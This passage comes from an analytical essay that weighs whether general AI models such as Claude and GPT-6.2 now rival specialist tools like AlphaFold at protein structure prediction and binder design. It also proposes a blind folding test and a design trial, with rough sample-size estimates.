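"Recall" in this dispute can mean either reproducing the stored structure of a particular protein or relying on patterns from related proteins. The closed-book score of 24.1 is evidence against the first, at least for the CASP16 targets. The second fits both the success with databases and the failure without matches. But specialized models also rely on such patterns, as the tests of AlphaFold's reliance on training structures showed, so if this kind of recall disqualifies Claude, it also disqualifies part of AlphaFold's record.

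### Weighing the two readings

The case for a step change rests on breadth and speed. Models built for conversation and programming can now draw shapes for working binders, follow design instructions in plain language and, in Claude's case, predict sequences better than any open specialist in Tu's comparison. Most of the gain in sequence knowledge came in the last few releases. Opus 4.6 had almost no knowledge of obscure proteins, so anyone extrapolating from it would have badly underestimated the later models.

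The case against a step change is that the results depended on specialist programs or known related proteins. OpenAI's designs needed specialist programs for sequences and filtering, and still had a lower success rate than a 2023 model. Anthropic's best-documented designs came from specialist programs. The folding agents did well when they had known relatives to work from and poorly when they didn't. Fable 5.2 is the clearest example, because it models protein sequences better than the specialist programs but can hardly predict a protein's shape from its sequence on its own.

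The second reading fits the evidence better for structure prediction, where general models remain well behind. For design, the results are compatible with general models nearly matching specialist ones on some tasks, but nobody has made a fair comparison. Sequence prediction is the one area where a general model seems to have overtaken open specialist models. Even there, the gain can't be compared with ten years of progress at the earlier rate, because Tu's test has no past specialist scores from which to draw a trend.

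### The test that would decide

A blind folding test on proteins without known relatives would separate the two readings. Laboratories would supply sequences whose structures they had solved but not published. The organisers would keep only proteins for which a search finds no similar structure and few related sequences. Each protein would go to four entrants, with one submission each:

1. the general model alone, able to write code but not to search databases
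2. the general model with databases, but no specialist networks
3. a current specialist model with the same databases
4. the general model with the databases and the specialist.

If the second entrant matched the third, general models would rival specialists at folding. If the first also scored far above 24, the ability would lie in the model itself. If only the fourth matched the third, tools would explain the gains, and if the fourth scored highest, the general model would be adding something by managing the tools. Sixteen proteins would probably be enough to detect a gap like the one in *Dream-Folding-Bench*. If the difference between two entrants on a single protein has a standard deviation of 20 points, that many proteins would give a 95% margin of about ten points either way.

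CASP17 can't serve this purpose because entries closed in August, before OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2, and the next round is due in 2028. Using the PDB would be faster. It publishes the sequences of new entries a few days before their structures, so organisers could collect suitable proteins every week.

Design needs a separate trial, in which one laboratory tests binders from a general model and a current specialist system against the same targets, without knowing which system made each one. Both systems should use the same filter and definition of binding. If the true success rates were 11% and 19%, about 300 designs from each system would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial should cover perhaps 20 targets instead of five, because success varies so much between targets. The laboratory capacity exists, since Anthropic and Adaptyv Bio have announced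 a design competition that will pay for tests of more than 5,000 designs.
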